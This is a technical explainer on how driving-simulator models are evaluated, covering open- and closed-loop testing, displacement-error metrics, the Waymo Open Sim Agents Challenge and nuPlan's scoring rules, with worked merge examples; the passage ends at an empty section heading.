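# Open-loop metrics and closed-loop benchmarks for driving simulators: minADE, minFDE, WOSAC and nuPlan

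## What does it mean to test a driving simulator in open loop or closed loop?

A driving simulator is software that moves virtual cars, cyclists and pedestrians through a model of real streets, so engineers can test an automated vehicle's driving software without putting it on the road. Many research simulators start from a *log*, a recording of a real drive that contains the positions of every road user the sensors detected, typically sampled ten times a second. The vehicle that carried the sensors is the *ego vehicle*, and simulations usually test how it drives.

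Researchers score the models that drive in these simulators in two ways. In *open-loop evaluation*, they compare a model's output with the driving log, and the output does not affect the model's next input. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the simulator executes the output, so it determines the next state of the scene and the model's next input. A model can score well on one and poorly on the other.

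Developers use simulation because road testing is slow, expensive and unrepeatable. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) write in *SimNet* that validating a system on the road takes thousands or even millions of miles, and that two versions of the software can never meet exactly the same situation. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in simulation. In simulation, developers can include events too rare to record in any number, such as a tornado. They can also test what would have happened if the car had acted differently, for instance whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded, which a log can't show because the car did yield.

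### One merge, two tests

In an example log, a human drives the ego vehicle down an on-ramp towards a busy road. A truck is in the lane the ego vehicle has to join, and another car follows the ego vehicle down the ramp. The human accelerates at 2 m/s² and merges ahead of the truck. Given the same scene, a *planner*, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's motion, might instead output a plan to hold speed and merge behind the truck.

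In an open-loop test, the planner receives the map, the route and everyone's recent motion, and returns a trajectory for the next several seconds. The evaluator measures how far this trajectory lies from the one the human drove. The clock then advances one step, and the ego vehicle moves to where the human took it. In nuPlan, one of the field's two main benchmarks, the open-loop simulation replays the entire log, including the ego vehicle's motion, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). So at the next query the ego vehicle is back on the human's path at the human's speed, no matter how often the planner's output is to hang back.

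The closed-loop test begins with the same query and the same output, but a controller then steers the simulated car along the start of the planned trajectory. A simple motion model computes where the car is a moment later, and that position goes into the planner's next input. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure as a loop of three operations: observe the state, choose an action, and compute the next state from the action. The feedback enters at the third operation. After three seconds the simulated ego vehicle is 9 metres short of its recorded position, and after five seconds it is 25 metres short, in a situation that is not in the recording. A simulated future produced step by step in this way is called a *rollout*. The evaluator can check whether the ego vehicle hit anything in the rollout, left the road, or failed to merge.

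*nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) points out that merging now and merging later can be equally good driving, yet an open-loop distance error penalises whichever one the human did not choose. Open-loop evaluation also misses the way small errors carry a model into unfamiliar states. But because it never leaves the recording, it doesn't require assumptions about how other drivers would have responded. Closed-loop evaluation requires them at every step, and its scores are only as good as those assumptions.

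### Forecasting, planning and simulating

Three tasks produce future trajectories in a scene like this one, and it is easy to take a score on one for a score on another. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, separate them by output, by the usual kind of test and by aim:

| Task | Output | Usual test | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting other road users | Positions, headings and velocities over the future time steps | Open loop | Kinematic accuracy, and coverage of the different things that might happen |
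| Planning the ego vehicle's motion | Positions and headings of one vehicle, or control commands | Closed loop | Safety, comfort, progress |
| Simulating traffic | The sequence of future observations of the whole scene | Closed loop | Distributional realism |

A good forecast for the truck includes both a future in which it makes room and one in which it does not. A planner normally has to commit to a single trajectory. It also has a destination, which Caesar and colleagues note is missing from forecasting datasets. Its trajectory must be one that a real vehicle can drive, a constraint that Montali and colleagues apply only to planning. "Distributional realism" means that over many rollouts the simulated trucks should yield about as often, and in about the same ways, as real trucks do. If every simulated truck yielded, merging would look easier than it is on real roads.

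The three roles are easy to confuse because the same models appear in all of them. A *sim agent*, a simulated road user controlled by a model, can execute a forecast as its plan or run a copy of a planner. Most entrants to the 2023 challenge adapted existing forecasting models. According to Dauner and colleagues, most learned planners are also trained to forecast, using human driving data to predict the ego vehicle's own future.

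Of the two main closed-loop benchmarks, nuPlan mainly tests planners, while the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) tests the simulated traffic. In nuPlan, from the company Motional, the benchmark supplies the traffic, the entrant supplies the planner, and the scores describe how the ego vehicle drove. nuPlan also has an open-loop score. In WOSAC, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants are given one second of history and must produce 32 joint futures for all the agents in the scene, each eight seconds long. Entrants simulate the ego vehicle too, but they must keep its model separate from the model of the other agents, so that in principle the traffic could run with a new release of the driving software. Waymo is holding no formal challenges in 2026, but the leaderboards are still open to new submissions, according to its *Challenges* page.

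WOSAC's rules also specify what "closed loop" requires of traffic. Montali and colleagues give two short algorithms, one valid and one invalid. The valid one runs at 10 Hz, and at every step each agent's model receives the latest positions of all the other agents and returns only its own agent's next position. In the invalid one, each agent's model receives the initial history once and returns all eight seconds of motion at once, which does not qualify as closed loop however accurate the forecast is.

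"Closed loop" here describes how the future is generated, not what the evaluator compares it with. nuPlan's closed-loop scores check the drive against criteria such as collisions, speed limits and progress. WOSAC instead measures how probable the recorded future is, given the 32 simulated ones.

### When the ego vehicle leaves the log

The simplest way to simulate traffic in a closed-loop test is *log replay*, which moves every other road user exactly as recorded. This works as long as the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded path. Once it departs, its behaviour in the simulation differs from the log in position, heading, speed or acceleration, a difference that Montali and colleagues call *pose divergence*.

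In the merge scene, suppose the following car stayed 20 metres behind the human-driven ego vehicle all the way down the ramp. When the planner takes over and holds its speed, the replayed car still speeds up as its driver did, and it hits the ego vehicle from behind between the fourth and fifth second. A real driver would have slowed down. Bergamini and colleagues describe the same problem when the ego vehicle brakes slightly. When they tested one learned planner, it had 60 rear collisions in log replay and 2 in traffic that could react, although some of the 60 were the planner's fault because it stayed stopped at a green light. Replay can also hide faults. That planner tended to wait at an intersection until a neighbouring car moved, which replay didn't reveal because the neighbouring cars always moved as recorded.

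The substitutes for replay are rules and learned models. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the vehicle in front:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^{\ast}/s)^{2}\,\bigr], \qquad \text{where } s^{\ast} = s_0 + Tv + \frac{v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\,\Delta v$$

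- $v$ is the car's speed and $v_0$ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road (120 km/h in the original paper).
- $a$ is the maximum acceleration (0.73 m/s²) and $b$ a comfortable deceleration (1.67 m/s²).
- $\delta$ controls how acceleration tails off as the car nears $v_0$; Treiber and colleagues use 4.
- $s$ is the actual gap to the vehicle in front, bumper to bumper, and $s^{\ast}$ the desired gap.
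- $s_0$ is the gap that drivers keep when stationary, and $T$ the time headway they keep when moving (1.6 s).
- $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, the car's own speed minus that of the vehicle in front.

(The full formula has one more term in the desired gap, which Treiber and colleagues set to zero.)

With no car ahead, the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$. That term grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap, so the car brakes as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired one. The closing-speed term in $s^{\ast}$ makes the car brake in anticipation. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the smallest constant deceleration that avoids a crash is $v^2/2s$. When the approach is fast, IDM brakes at roughly the square of that value divided by $b$, so it brakes more gently than the minimum in comfortable situations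 and harder in emergencies. This is why Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free.

In the merge example, suppose a car with these parameters is in the main lane at 25 m/s, with $s_0$ at 2 metres. On an empty road it accelerates at 0.5 m/s². If the ego vehicle joins 40 metres ahead of it at 23 m/s, the desired gap is about 65 metres, and the car brakes at about 1.4 m/s². A replayed car would have continued as recorded. Treiber and colleagues built the formula for a single lane, so it doesn't include lane changes or any response to a vehicle that is still on the ramp.

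The IDM formula sets only a car's speed, so a simulator also needs a rule for the car's path. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan's reactive mode, in which each vehicle starts with its logged position and speed and then follows the centre line of its lane. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their logged movements, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. In Waymax, a simulator from Waymo and Google DeepMind, IDM agents follow their recorded paths and change only their speed.

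Learned sim agents get their behaviour from data. In SimNet, a neural network takes a bird's-eye picture of the scene around each road user and outputs that road user's steering and speed for one step. The simulator moves every road user, draws the new scene and repeats. In 2025, *nuPlan-R* replaced nuPlan's IDM vehicles with learned ones. Montali and colleagues judge replayed traffic too aggressive and IDM traffic too accommodating, which is the case for using learned vehicles instead.

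### The two datasets

WOSAC uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). By Waymo's current count, the dataset holds 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours, recorded at 10 Hz in six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues selected the segments by searching a much larger body of recordings for interactions such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021), so the segments are not a random sample of driving. Each scene in the challenge is a 9.1-second window from one of these segments, with 1.1 seconds of history, 8 seconds to simulate and up to 128 road users.

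The nuPlan dataset is larger, with 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, sorted into 73 scenario types. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds. Karnchanachari and colleagues left out heavy rain and night driving, which would have degraded the automatic labels, and had people drive the ego vehicle throughout so that planners would not imitate another automated driver. WOMD mixes manual and autonomous driving and does not mark which is which. In some WOSAC scenes, entrants must therefore imitate a recorded ego vehicle that was driven by Waymo's software.

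## What do minADE and minFDE measure?

Open-loop scores are based on the distance in metres between a road user's predicted position and its logged position at the same moment. The *average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance over all time steps, and the *final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Forecasting models usually return several possible paths for each road user. Benchmarks compute both errors for every path and keep the lowest value of each, which gives minADE and minFDE.

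Let $y_t$ be the logged position at step $t$, $\hat y_t^{(k)}$ the position in the $k$-th of $K$ predicted paths, and $T$ the number of steps. The standard formulas, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) collect in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, are:

$$\mathrm{ADE}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t^{(k)}-y_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}_k=\lVert \hat y_T^{(k)}-y_T\rVert$$

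$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_k \mathrm{ADE}_k, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}=\min_k \mathrm{FDE}_k$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and $K$ is usually 1, 5, 6 or 10. The *miss rate* uses the same endpoint distances but asks only whether any path came close enough. A road user counts as a miss if none of the $K$ endpoints lies within a threshold $\delta$ of the logged one, and the miss rate is the share of misses among all $N$ road users:

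$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{minFDE}_n>\delta\right]$$

### A worked example

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s, and a model predicts two possible paths for its next three seconds, in one-second steps. Path 1 stays in the lane but is too slow. Path 2 has the right forward speed but swings 3 metres to the left, as if to pass a parked van, and is on its way back when the prediction ends. Positions are given as metres forward and metres to the left.

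| Time | Log | Path 1 | Error | Path 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (9, 0) | 1 | (10, 3) | 3 |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (18, 0) | 2 | (20, 3) | 3 |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (27, 0) | 3 | (30, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| ADE | | | 2 | | 2.5 |
| FDE | | | 3 | | 1.5 |

So minADE is 2 metres, from path 1, and minFDE is 1.5 metres, from path 2. With a threshold of 2 metres, the car does not count as a miss, because path 2's final error is below the threshold.

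Benchmarks differ on whether the two minimums may come from different paths. Ettinger and colleagues minimise each error separately for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, as above. *LANet* (2025), which follows the official metrics of the Argoverse 2 forecasting benchmark, takes the path with the smallest endpoint error and reports that path's ADE as minADE. The example's minADE is 2.5 metres under that rule.

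They also differ on what counts as a miss. In Argoverse 2, a path misses if it ends more than 2 metres from the logged endpoint. Ettinger and colleagues set sideways and lengthways limits, to separate ending up in the wrong lane from misjudging the speed, and made them stricter for slow road users and short horizons. After eight seconds, the limits for a fast vehicle are 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthways, and those for a slow one can be as little as half that. After three seconds, the limits are at most 1 metre sideways and 2 metres lengthways, so both paths in the example would miss.

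### Why only the best guess counts

A log records only one of several possible futures. In the merge scene with the truck, suppose half of all drivers would merge ahead of it and half behind. If a model may output only one path, and training penalises its distance from the log, it tends to learn the average of the two, which is a path right beside the truck. The remedy is to let the model make several guesses and score only the closest one, so that it can use one guess for each manoeuvre without being penalised for the others. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, trace this method to work on generating 3D point clouds, from which trajectory forecasting adopted it.

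minADE and minFDE also don't depend on the probability a model assigns to each path. A model that gives the correct path a probability of 1% gets the same minADE as one that gives it 99%. An extra guess can lower the minimum but never raise it, so scores with different $K$ are not comparable. When Ettinger and colleagues let a model make more guesses, its minADE kept improving. Mean average precision (mAP), which uses the model's confidence in each path, peaked at three guesses for the 3- and 5-second horizons and at six for 8 seconds.

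Thiede and Brahma proved that a model that minimises the best-guess error over many random guesses learns a density approximately proportional to the square root of the true one. Where the true density is nine times lower, the model's is only three times lower, so unlikely manoeuvres come up too often. The reason is that one more guess in a crowded region barely reduces the expected error, while a guess in a sparse region occasionally prevents a very large one. They checked the result in one dimension by drawing 256 guesses at a time from a normal distribution raised to various powers. The error was lowest at a power of 0.5, whereas a faithful copy of the distribution has a power of 1. They conclude that the best-guess error, used as a metric, favours models whose distribution is too spread out.

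Knoche, de Geus and Leibe point out in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) that when a model makes six guesses, minFDE can reward it for putting several of them close together in the most likely region, because this reduces the error in the most common case. A second guess inside the same target window doesn't improve the miss rate, so that metric favours a wider spread, as does mAP.

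Knoche and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by picking six paths from the same trained model in two ways. When they picked paths to minimise distance, minFDE on Waymo's test set was 1.03 metres and the miss rate was 12.0%. When they picked paths to cover as many windows as possible, minFDE rose to 1.33 metres and the miss rate fell to 9.0%. That 0.30-metre difference in minFDE is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the twelve earlier results in their comparison, which range from 1.05 to 1.18 metres.

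### Errors per road user and errors per scene

The metrics so far take a separate minimum for each road user, which causes trouble when road users affect each other, as in a merge. Suppose cars A and B approach a point where two lanes become one, side by side at 10 m/s. In the log, A goes first and B yields. A car that goes first covers 10, 20 and 30 metres after one, two and three seconds, and a car that yields covers 7, 14 and 18. A predicted path with the wrong choice is therefore off by 3, 6 and 12 metres, which gives an ADE of 7 metres.

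A model outputs two joint futures, "both go" and "both yield". The first is a crash and the second a deadlock.

| Joint future | ADE of car A | ADE of car B | Mean of both cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Both yield | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Car A's best path comes from "both go" and matches the log exactly. Car B's best path, from "both yield", is also exact. The per-agent minADE is zero for both cars, although neither future is one that two sensible drivers would produce. The joint error takes the average over cars first and the minimum afterwards:

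$$\text{per-agent}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\min_k \mathrm{ADE}_{n,k}, \qquad \text{joint}=\min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathrm{ADE}_{n,k}$$

Here the joint minADE is 3.5 metres and the joint minFDE is 6 metres. A better model that offered "A goes, B yields" and "A yields, B goes" would score zero on both versions, so the two models' scores differ only on the joint version.

In *Joint Metrics Matter*, Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) describe the per-agent score as mixing and matching the best predictions from different futures. On recordings of pedestrians, with 20 futures per scene, they found that joint errors were often about twice the per-agent ones. When they added a joint term to an existing model's training objective, the resulting model had 7% lower joint errors and 16% fewer collisions between predicted pedestrians than the previous best method.

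Ettinger and colleagues use joint errors for pairs of interacting road users. When a model forecasts each road user separately, they combine the paths into pairs and keep the pairs with the highest product of probabilities, which treats the two road users' choices as independent. A simple model they trained on pairs had a joint minADE of 3.81 metres for vehicles at eight seconds, compared with 4.16 metres for the same kind of model trained on single road users.

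Even the joint error doesn't show whether a prediction contains a crash. In the example, the crash and the deadlock both score 3.5 metres. Waymo's forecasting benchmark therefore has a separate *overlap rate*, which measures how often any road user in the model's most confident joint prediction overlaps with another.

### What the errors measure well

Displacement errors are a good measure of how accurately a model extrapolates motion, and they show whether it uses the scene. Ettinger and colleagues allowed a neural network six guesses and varied only its inputs. With only each road user's recent motion, its minADE for vehicles at eight seconds was 2.63 metres. Adding the road map reduced this to 1.54, modelling interactions between road users to 1.36, and including the traffic lights to 1.34. This ordering is plausible, and differences in metres are easy to interpret.

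minADE and minFDE are easy to reproduce because anyone using the same predictions, log and formula gets the same values. A low minADE means that at least one predicted trajectory was close to what happened, but not that a planner could identify which one. Noise in the log limits how low the errors can go, because even a perfect forecast would differ from the recorded track.

### How forecasting benchmarks report them

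The two large forecasting benchmarks still publish minADE, minFDE and the miss rate, but according to Knoche and colleagues both now rank models mainly by scores that include probabilities. Argoverse 2 uses *brier-minFDE*, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the path with the best endpoint. If the model in the first example had given path 2 a probability of 0.9, its score would be 1.51, and with a probability of 0.1 it would be 2.31. The penalty is at most 1, so when even the best endpoint is many metres off, most of the score still comes from distance.

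Waymo's main forecasting score is *soft mAP*. The evaluator sorts all predicted paths in the dataset by confidence and treats each as a detection. The most confident path that ends inside a road user's target window is a hit, and paths that end outside it are false alarms. Ordinary mAP also counts further paths inside the window as false alarms, while soft mAP ignores them. The evaluator computes average precision separately for eight types of movement, such as going straight, turning left or standing still, and takes the mean, so rare U-turns weigh as much as common straight drives. When Knoche and colleagues tested a model with two sets of paths, the window-covering set had a soft mAP of 0.50 and the distance-minimising set had 0.16, despite its better minFDE.

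Planning benchmarks have kept plainer distances. nuPlan's open-loop score, for instance, combines displacement errors with heading errors for a planner's single path.

### The same formula in closed loop

Simulation researchers also use this formula to compute ADE between a rollout and the log. The planner that merged behind the truck was 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 metres behind the human's position at one-second intervals, so its ADE is 11 metres and its FDE is 25 metres. Its merge may still have been good, which is why Montali and colleagues see limited value in scoring simulations by how well they reconstruct the log.

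Closed-loop ADE therefore measures similarity to the recorded driver, and Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) interpret it that way in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They trained a driving model on recordings from Boston, then adapted it to Singapore by having copies of it drive together on Singapore's map. During the adaptation, its ADE fell from about 9 metres to about 7. The model stayed on the road far better, but its speeds and accelerations became less like those of human drivers. They report ADE to supplement WOSAC's realism score and the rate at which cars reach their goals, and say it is not a good closed-loop metric because the aim is not to imitate the human completely.

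Distance from the log can also miss large differences in safety. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) compares a model trained only on logs with one also trained on its own rollouts, using distance from the log as a stand-in for progress along the route. On the nuScenes dataset, when the models replanned once a second, the first collided in 2.74% of rollouts and the second in 2.00%, but their distances were identical at every half-second of the six-second drive. A shift of a few decimetres can cause or prevent a collision but hardly changes an average over six seconds.

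The minimum also changes meaning in closed loop, because it is taken over whole simulations. TrafficSim, which introduced an earlier learned simulator, used the lowest error from 15 simulations. WOSAC lists both the mean error (ADE) and the lowest error (minADE) from 32 simulations alongside its realism score. A baseline that submitted the same rollout 32 times had an ADE and a minADE of 2.50 metres. MVTE, the winning entry in 2023, had an ADE of 3.86 metres and a minADE of 1.67 metres. Its simulations were further from the log than the baseline on average, but they varied enough for one of them to be closer.

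## How does nuPlan score a planner?

nuPlan gives a planner three scores, each from 0 to 100. The *open-loop score* (OLS) measures how closely the planner's trajectories match the human driver's. The two *closed-loop scores* measure how the simulated car drives: CLS-NR in non-reactive traffic (log replay) and CLS-R in reactive traffic (IDM). Each score is an average over many 15-second scenarios.

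### One scenario, step by step

In closed loop the simulator runs at 10 Hz, so it goes through the following cycle about 150 times per scenario.

1. The planner receives the current scene and up to two seconds of history. The official documentation from nuPlan (2023) lists the ego vehicle's position and route, the other road users, obstacles such as traffic cones, and the map. All positions come from the dataset's labels, so the planner doesn't have to cope with missed detections.
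2. The planner returns a trajectory that covers at least the next eight seconds, as a list of positions and headings with times.
3. A tracking controller compares this trajectory with the car's current state and computes an acceleration and a steering command.
4. A motion model applies those commands for a tenth of a second, which gives the car's new position.
5. The simulator moves everyone else, and the new scene goes to the planner.

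The planner has one second of computing time per cycle, ten times what it would have in a real car that replanned at the same rate.

The controller is a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard method that chooses the commands with the lowest weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared control effort. The motion model is a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel, neither of which can slip sideways:

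$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\varphi}{L}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates of the rear axle, $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the heading, $\varphi$ is the steering angle and $L$ is the distance between the axles. If a car with $L$ = 3 metres drives at 10 m/s with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, it moves 1 metre in one step and its heading changes by 1.7 degrees.

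nuPlan does not require the planner's trajectory to be one that a car could drive. A planner could return a path that jumps sideways out of a truck's way, and if the simulator put the car wherever the plan said, the jump would succeed. Karnchanachari and colleagues made a controller compulsory to prevent this kind of cheating. In practice, according to Dauner and colleagues, the LQR controller looks only at the first two seconds of each plan. The last six seconds have no effect on how the car moves.

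### The three modes

| Mode | Ego vehicle | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Log replay | Log replay | Log replay | OLS |
| Closed loop, non-reactive | Planner and controller | Log replay | Log replay | CLS-NR |
| Closed loop, reactive | Planner and controller | IDM | Log replay | CLS-R |

CLS-NR and CLS-R use the same formula, so any difference between a planner's two scores comes from the traffic. According to Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023), the advantage of non-reactive mode is that every planner faces the same recorded traffic. In reactive mode, the traffic differs between planners because the surrounding cars respond to each planner's driving.

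### The open-loop score

For OLS, the evaluator samples the planner's trajectory once per second of the scenario and compares it with the human driver's trajectory over the next 3, 5 and 8 seconds. It computes the average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE) and the average and final heading errors (AHE and FHE), where heading is the direction the car faces. It then averages each error over all sampled plans and all three horizons.

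Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the formula that converts an error $e$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_e=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{e}{e_{\max}}\right)$$

The limit $e_{\max}$ is 8 metres for the two displacement errors and 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees, for the two heading errors. Heading counts double in the average:

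$$\text{scenario OLS}=m\times\frac{s_{\mathrm{ADE}}+s_{\mathrm{FDE}}+2s_{\mathrm{AHE}}+2s_{\mathrm{FHE}}}{6}$$

A planner with an ADE of 1.6 metres, an FDE of 3.2 metres, an AHE of 0.04 radians and an FHE of 0.08 radians has scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9. The weighted average is 0.85, or 85 on the 100-point scale. (A table in nuPlan's documentation describes the four terms as all or nothing instead of gradual.)

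The factor $m$ is either 0 or 1 and depends on the miss rate. In nuPlan, a plan misses if it is too far from the human's path at any sampled moment up to the horizon, whereas a miss in the forecasting benchmarks depends only on the path's endpoint. The limits are 6 metres for the 3-second horizon, 8 metres for 5 seconds and 16 metres for 8 seconds. If more than 30% of the plans miss at any one horizon, $m$ is 0 and so is the scenario's score.

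This rule heavily penalizes the planner that merges behind the truck. Suppose the human drives down the ramp at 15 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² for five seconds and then stays at 25 m/s, while the planner always outputs a plan to hold the current speed. The ego vehicle is back in the human's position at every query, so each plan starts with no error. But five seconds ahead, the first plan is 25 metres behind the human, and the plan made four seconds later is still 9 metres behind. Five of the roughly fifteen sampled plans, more than 30%, miss at the 5-second horizon, so the scenario scores zero even though all the later plans match the human exactly.

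### The closed-loop score

In closed loop, the evaluator ignores the plans and scores the path that the car actually drove. Eight terms go into the score. Four are *multipliers*, which are 1 in a normal drive and can cut the score to a half or to nothing:

| Multiplier | Reduces the score to half if the ego vehicle | Reduces it to zero if the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | Hits one object, such as a traffic cone | Hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or more than one object |
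| Drivable area | – | Has a corner more than 0.3 m outside the mapped drivable area |
| Driving direction | Moves more than 2 m against the traffic within one second | Moves more than 6 m against it |
| Making progress | – | Covers less than 20% of the human's distance along the route |

The other four have weights that add up to 16:

| Weighted term | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 5 | 1 if it never falls below 0.95 s, otherwise 0 |
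| Progress | 5 | Distance along the route divided by the human's, at most 1 |
| Speed limit | 4 | Falls gradually from 1 to 0 with the size and duration of violations |
| Comfort | 2 | 1 if every measure stays within its limits, otherwise 0 |

The scenario score is the product of the multipliers $M$ times the weighted average of the terms $W$:

$$\text{scenario CLS}=\prod_{i\in M}s_i\times\frac{\sum_{j\in W}w_j s_j}{\sum_{j\in W}w_j}$$

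*Time to collision* is the time until the ego vehicle and another road user would touch if both kept their present speed and heading. The evaluator projects them forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, up to three seconds ahead. It leaves out road users behind the ego vehicle, and it includes those alongside only when the ego vehicle is between lanes or at an intersection. If the time to collision drops below 0.95 seconds at any moment, the planner loses all 31 of the 100 points that depend on this metric.

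The speed-limit term adds up the excess speed over the whole scenario and compares it with a constant excess of 2.23 m/s, or 5 mph:

$$s_{\text{speed}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\int \max(0,\,v-v_{\text{limit}})\,dt}{2.23\times 15}\right)$$

So a car that drives 5 mph over the limit the whole time scores 0 on this term, and one that does so for a third of the time scores two thirds.

The comfort metric limits forward acceleration to 2.40 m/s², braking to 4.05 m/s² and sideways acceleration to 4.89 m/s². It also limits how fast the car turns, how fast that turning rate changes, and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. nuPlan's developers chose these limits by examining human drives in the dataset.

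nuPlan's documentation says that the recorded trajectory no longer applies to the evaluation in closed loop. That is true of the path but not of the distance, because two of the eight terms use the human's progress as the yardstick. The ego vehicle may choose another lane or another moment to merge without losing points, as long as it stays on the road sections the human used and gets about as far. Matching the human's distance can also conflict with the speed-limit term. Dauner and colleagues note that the human drivers often exceeded the limit, which makes a perfect average practically impossible.

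The published descriptions of the score contain two errors. One table in the documentation gives driving direction a weight of 5, although it is a multiplier in the accompanying rules. Karnchanachari and colleagues print the formula without dividing by the sum of the weights, which would allow a scenario score of 16. The official software is internally consistent. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) recomputed scenario scores from the stored terms, and the results agreed with the official ones to within $10^{-15}$.

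### The same merge, clean and with a collision

The planner that stays behind the truck gets a different result in closed loop. Suppose it holds 15 m/s for seven seconds, merges, and then speeds up as the human did. In 15 seconds it covers 280 metres and the human covers 350, so its progress is 0.8. It also exceeds the speed limit by 1 m/s for two seconds. That adds up to 2 metres of excess out of an allowance of 33.45, so its speed-limit score is 0.94. In a second version of the same drive, the ego vehicle moves over too soon and hits the truck with its front bumper. Under nuPlan's rules, the ego vehicle is at fault for this collision.

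| Term | Weight | Clean merge | With collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | multiplier | 1 | 0 |
| Drivable area | multiplier | 1 | 1 |
| Driving direction | multiplier | 1 | 1 |
| Making progress | multiplier | 1 | 1 |
| Time to collision | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Speed limit | 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Comfort | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| **Scenario score** | | **0.92** | **0** |

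For the clean merge, the weighted average is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.94 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.92, and all the multipliers are 1, so the scenario scores 92 points. The same manoeuvre scored zero in open loop. With the collision, the weighted average is still 0.61, but a multiplier of 0 makes the score zero. If the ego vehicle had clipped a traffic cone instead of the truck, the score would have been half the weighted average, at most 46 points.

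Because of the multipliers, a small change in driving can change the score a lot. A car that drives safely, legally and smoothly but covers only 21% of the human's distance scores about 75 points, while at 19% it scores zero. A light touch at low speed lowers the score as much as a serious crash, because the evaluator records the energy of a collision but doesn't use it in the score.

A planner's CLS is the plain mean of its scenario scores, so it doesn't show how the planner lost its points. A CLS of 93 could come from perfect scores in 93% of scenarios and zeros in the rest, or from small deductions in every scenario. For this reason, *nuPlan-R* also reports a success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero.

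### What Val14 contains

nuPlan's organisers kept their test set hidden and have since closed the leaderboard. Most comparisons between planners now need a public substitute, and the usual one is Val14, which Dauner and colleagues drew from nuPlan's validation recordings. It has 1,118 scenarios, or about 4.7 hours of driving. They took up to 100 scenarios from each of the 14 types in the 2023 challenge, and started them at least 15 seconds apart so that no two overlap.

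Most of the types describe what the human was doing when the scenario began:

- **Intersections:** starting to go straight across at traffic lights, to turn left, or to turn right.
- **Other vehicles:** following a moving car, stopping behind one, driving behind a vehicle longer than 8 metres, driving near more than six moving vehicles, or standing still in traffic.
- **Manoeuvres and speeds:** starting a lane change, driving faster than 9 m/s, creeping along at 0.3 to 1.2 m/s, or accelerating sideways without turning at an intersection.
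- **People:** waiting for a pedestrian to cross, or driving through a pick-up and drop-off area.

The labels describe the recorded drive, so a planner in a "changing lane" scenario may stay in its lane. Val14 is not a sample of average driving, because its scenarios were chosen by type. The types also don't count equally, because the score is a mean over scenarios and some types had fewer than 100 available. Dauner and colleagues consider this imbalance minor, and report that their planner scored almost the same on Val14 (CLS-R 92, CLS-NR 93, OLS 84) as on the hidden test set (CLS-R 93, CLS-NR 93, OLS 83).

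One scenario can change the total score by at most 0.09 points. If two planners differ by half a point, the whole difference could come from six scenarios in which only one of them crashed.

Val14 is still in use. *Mosaic* (2026), a framework that combines rule-based and learned planners, reports both closed-loop scores on it. Researchers also use two other sets, Test14-random and Test14-hard. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes them as having the same 14 types.

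### How the 2023 challenge combined the scores

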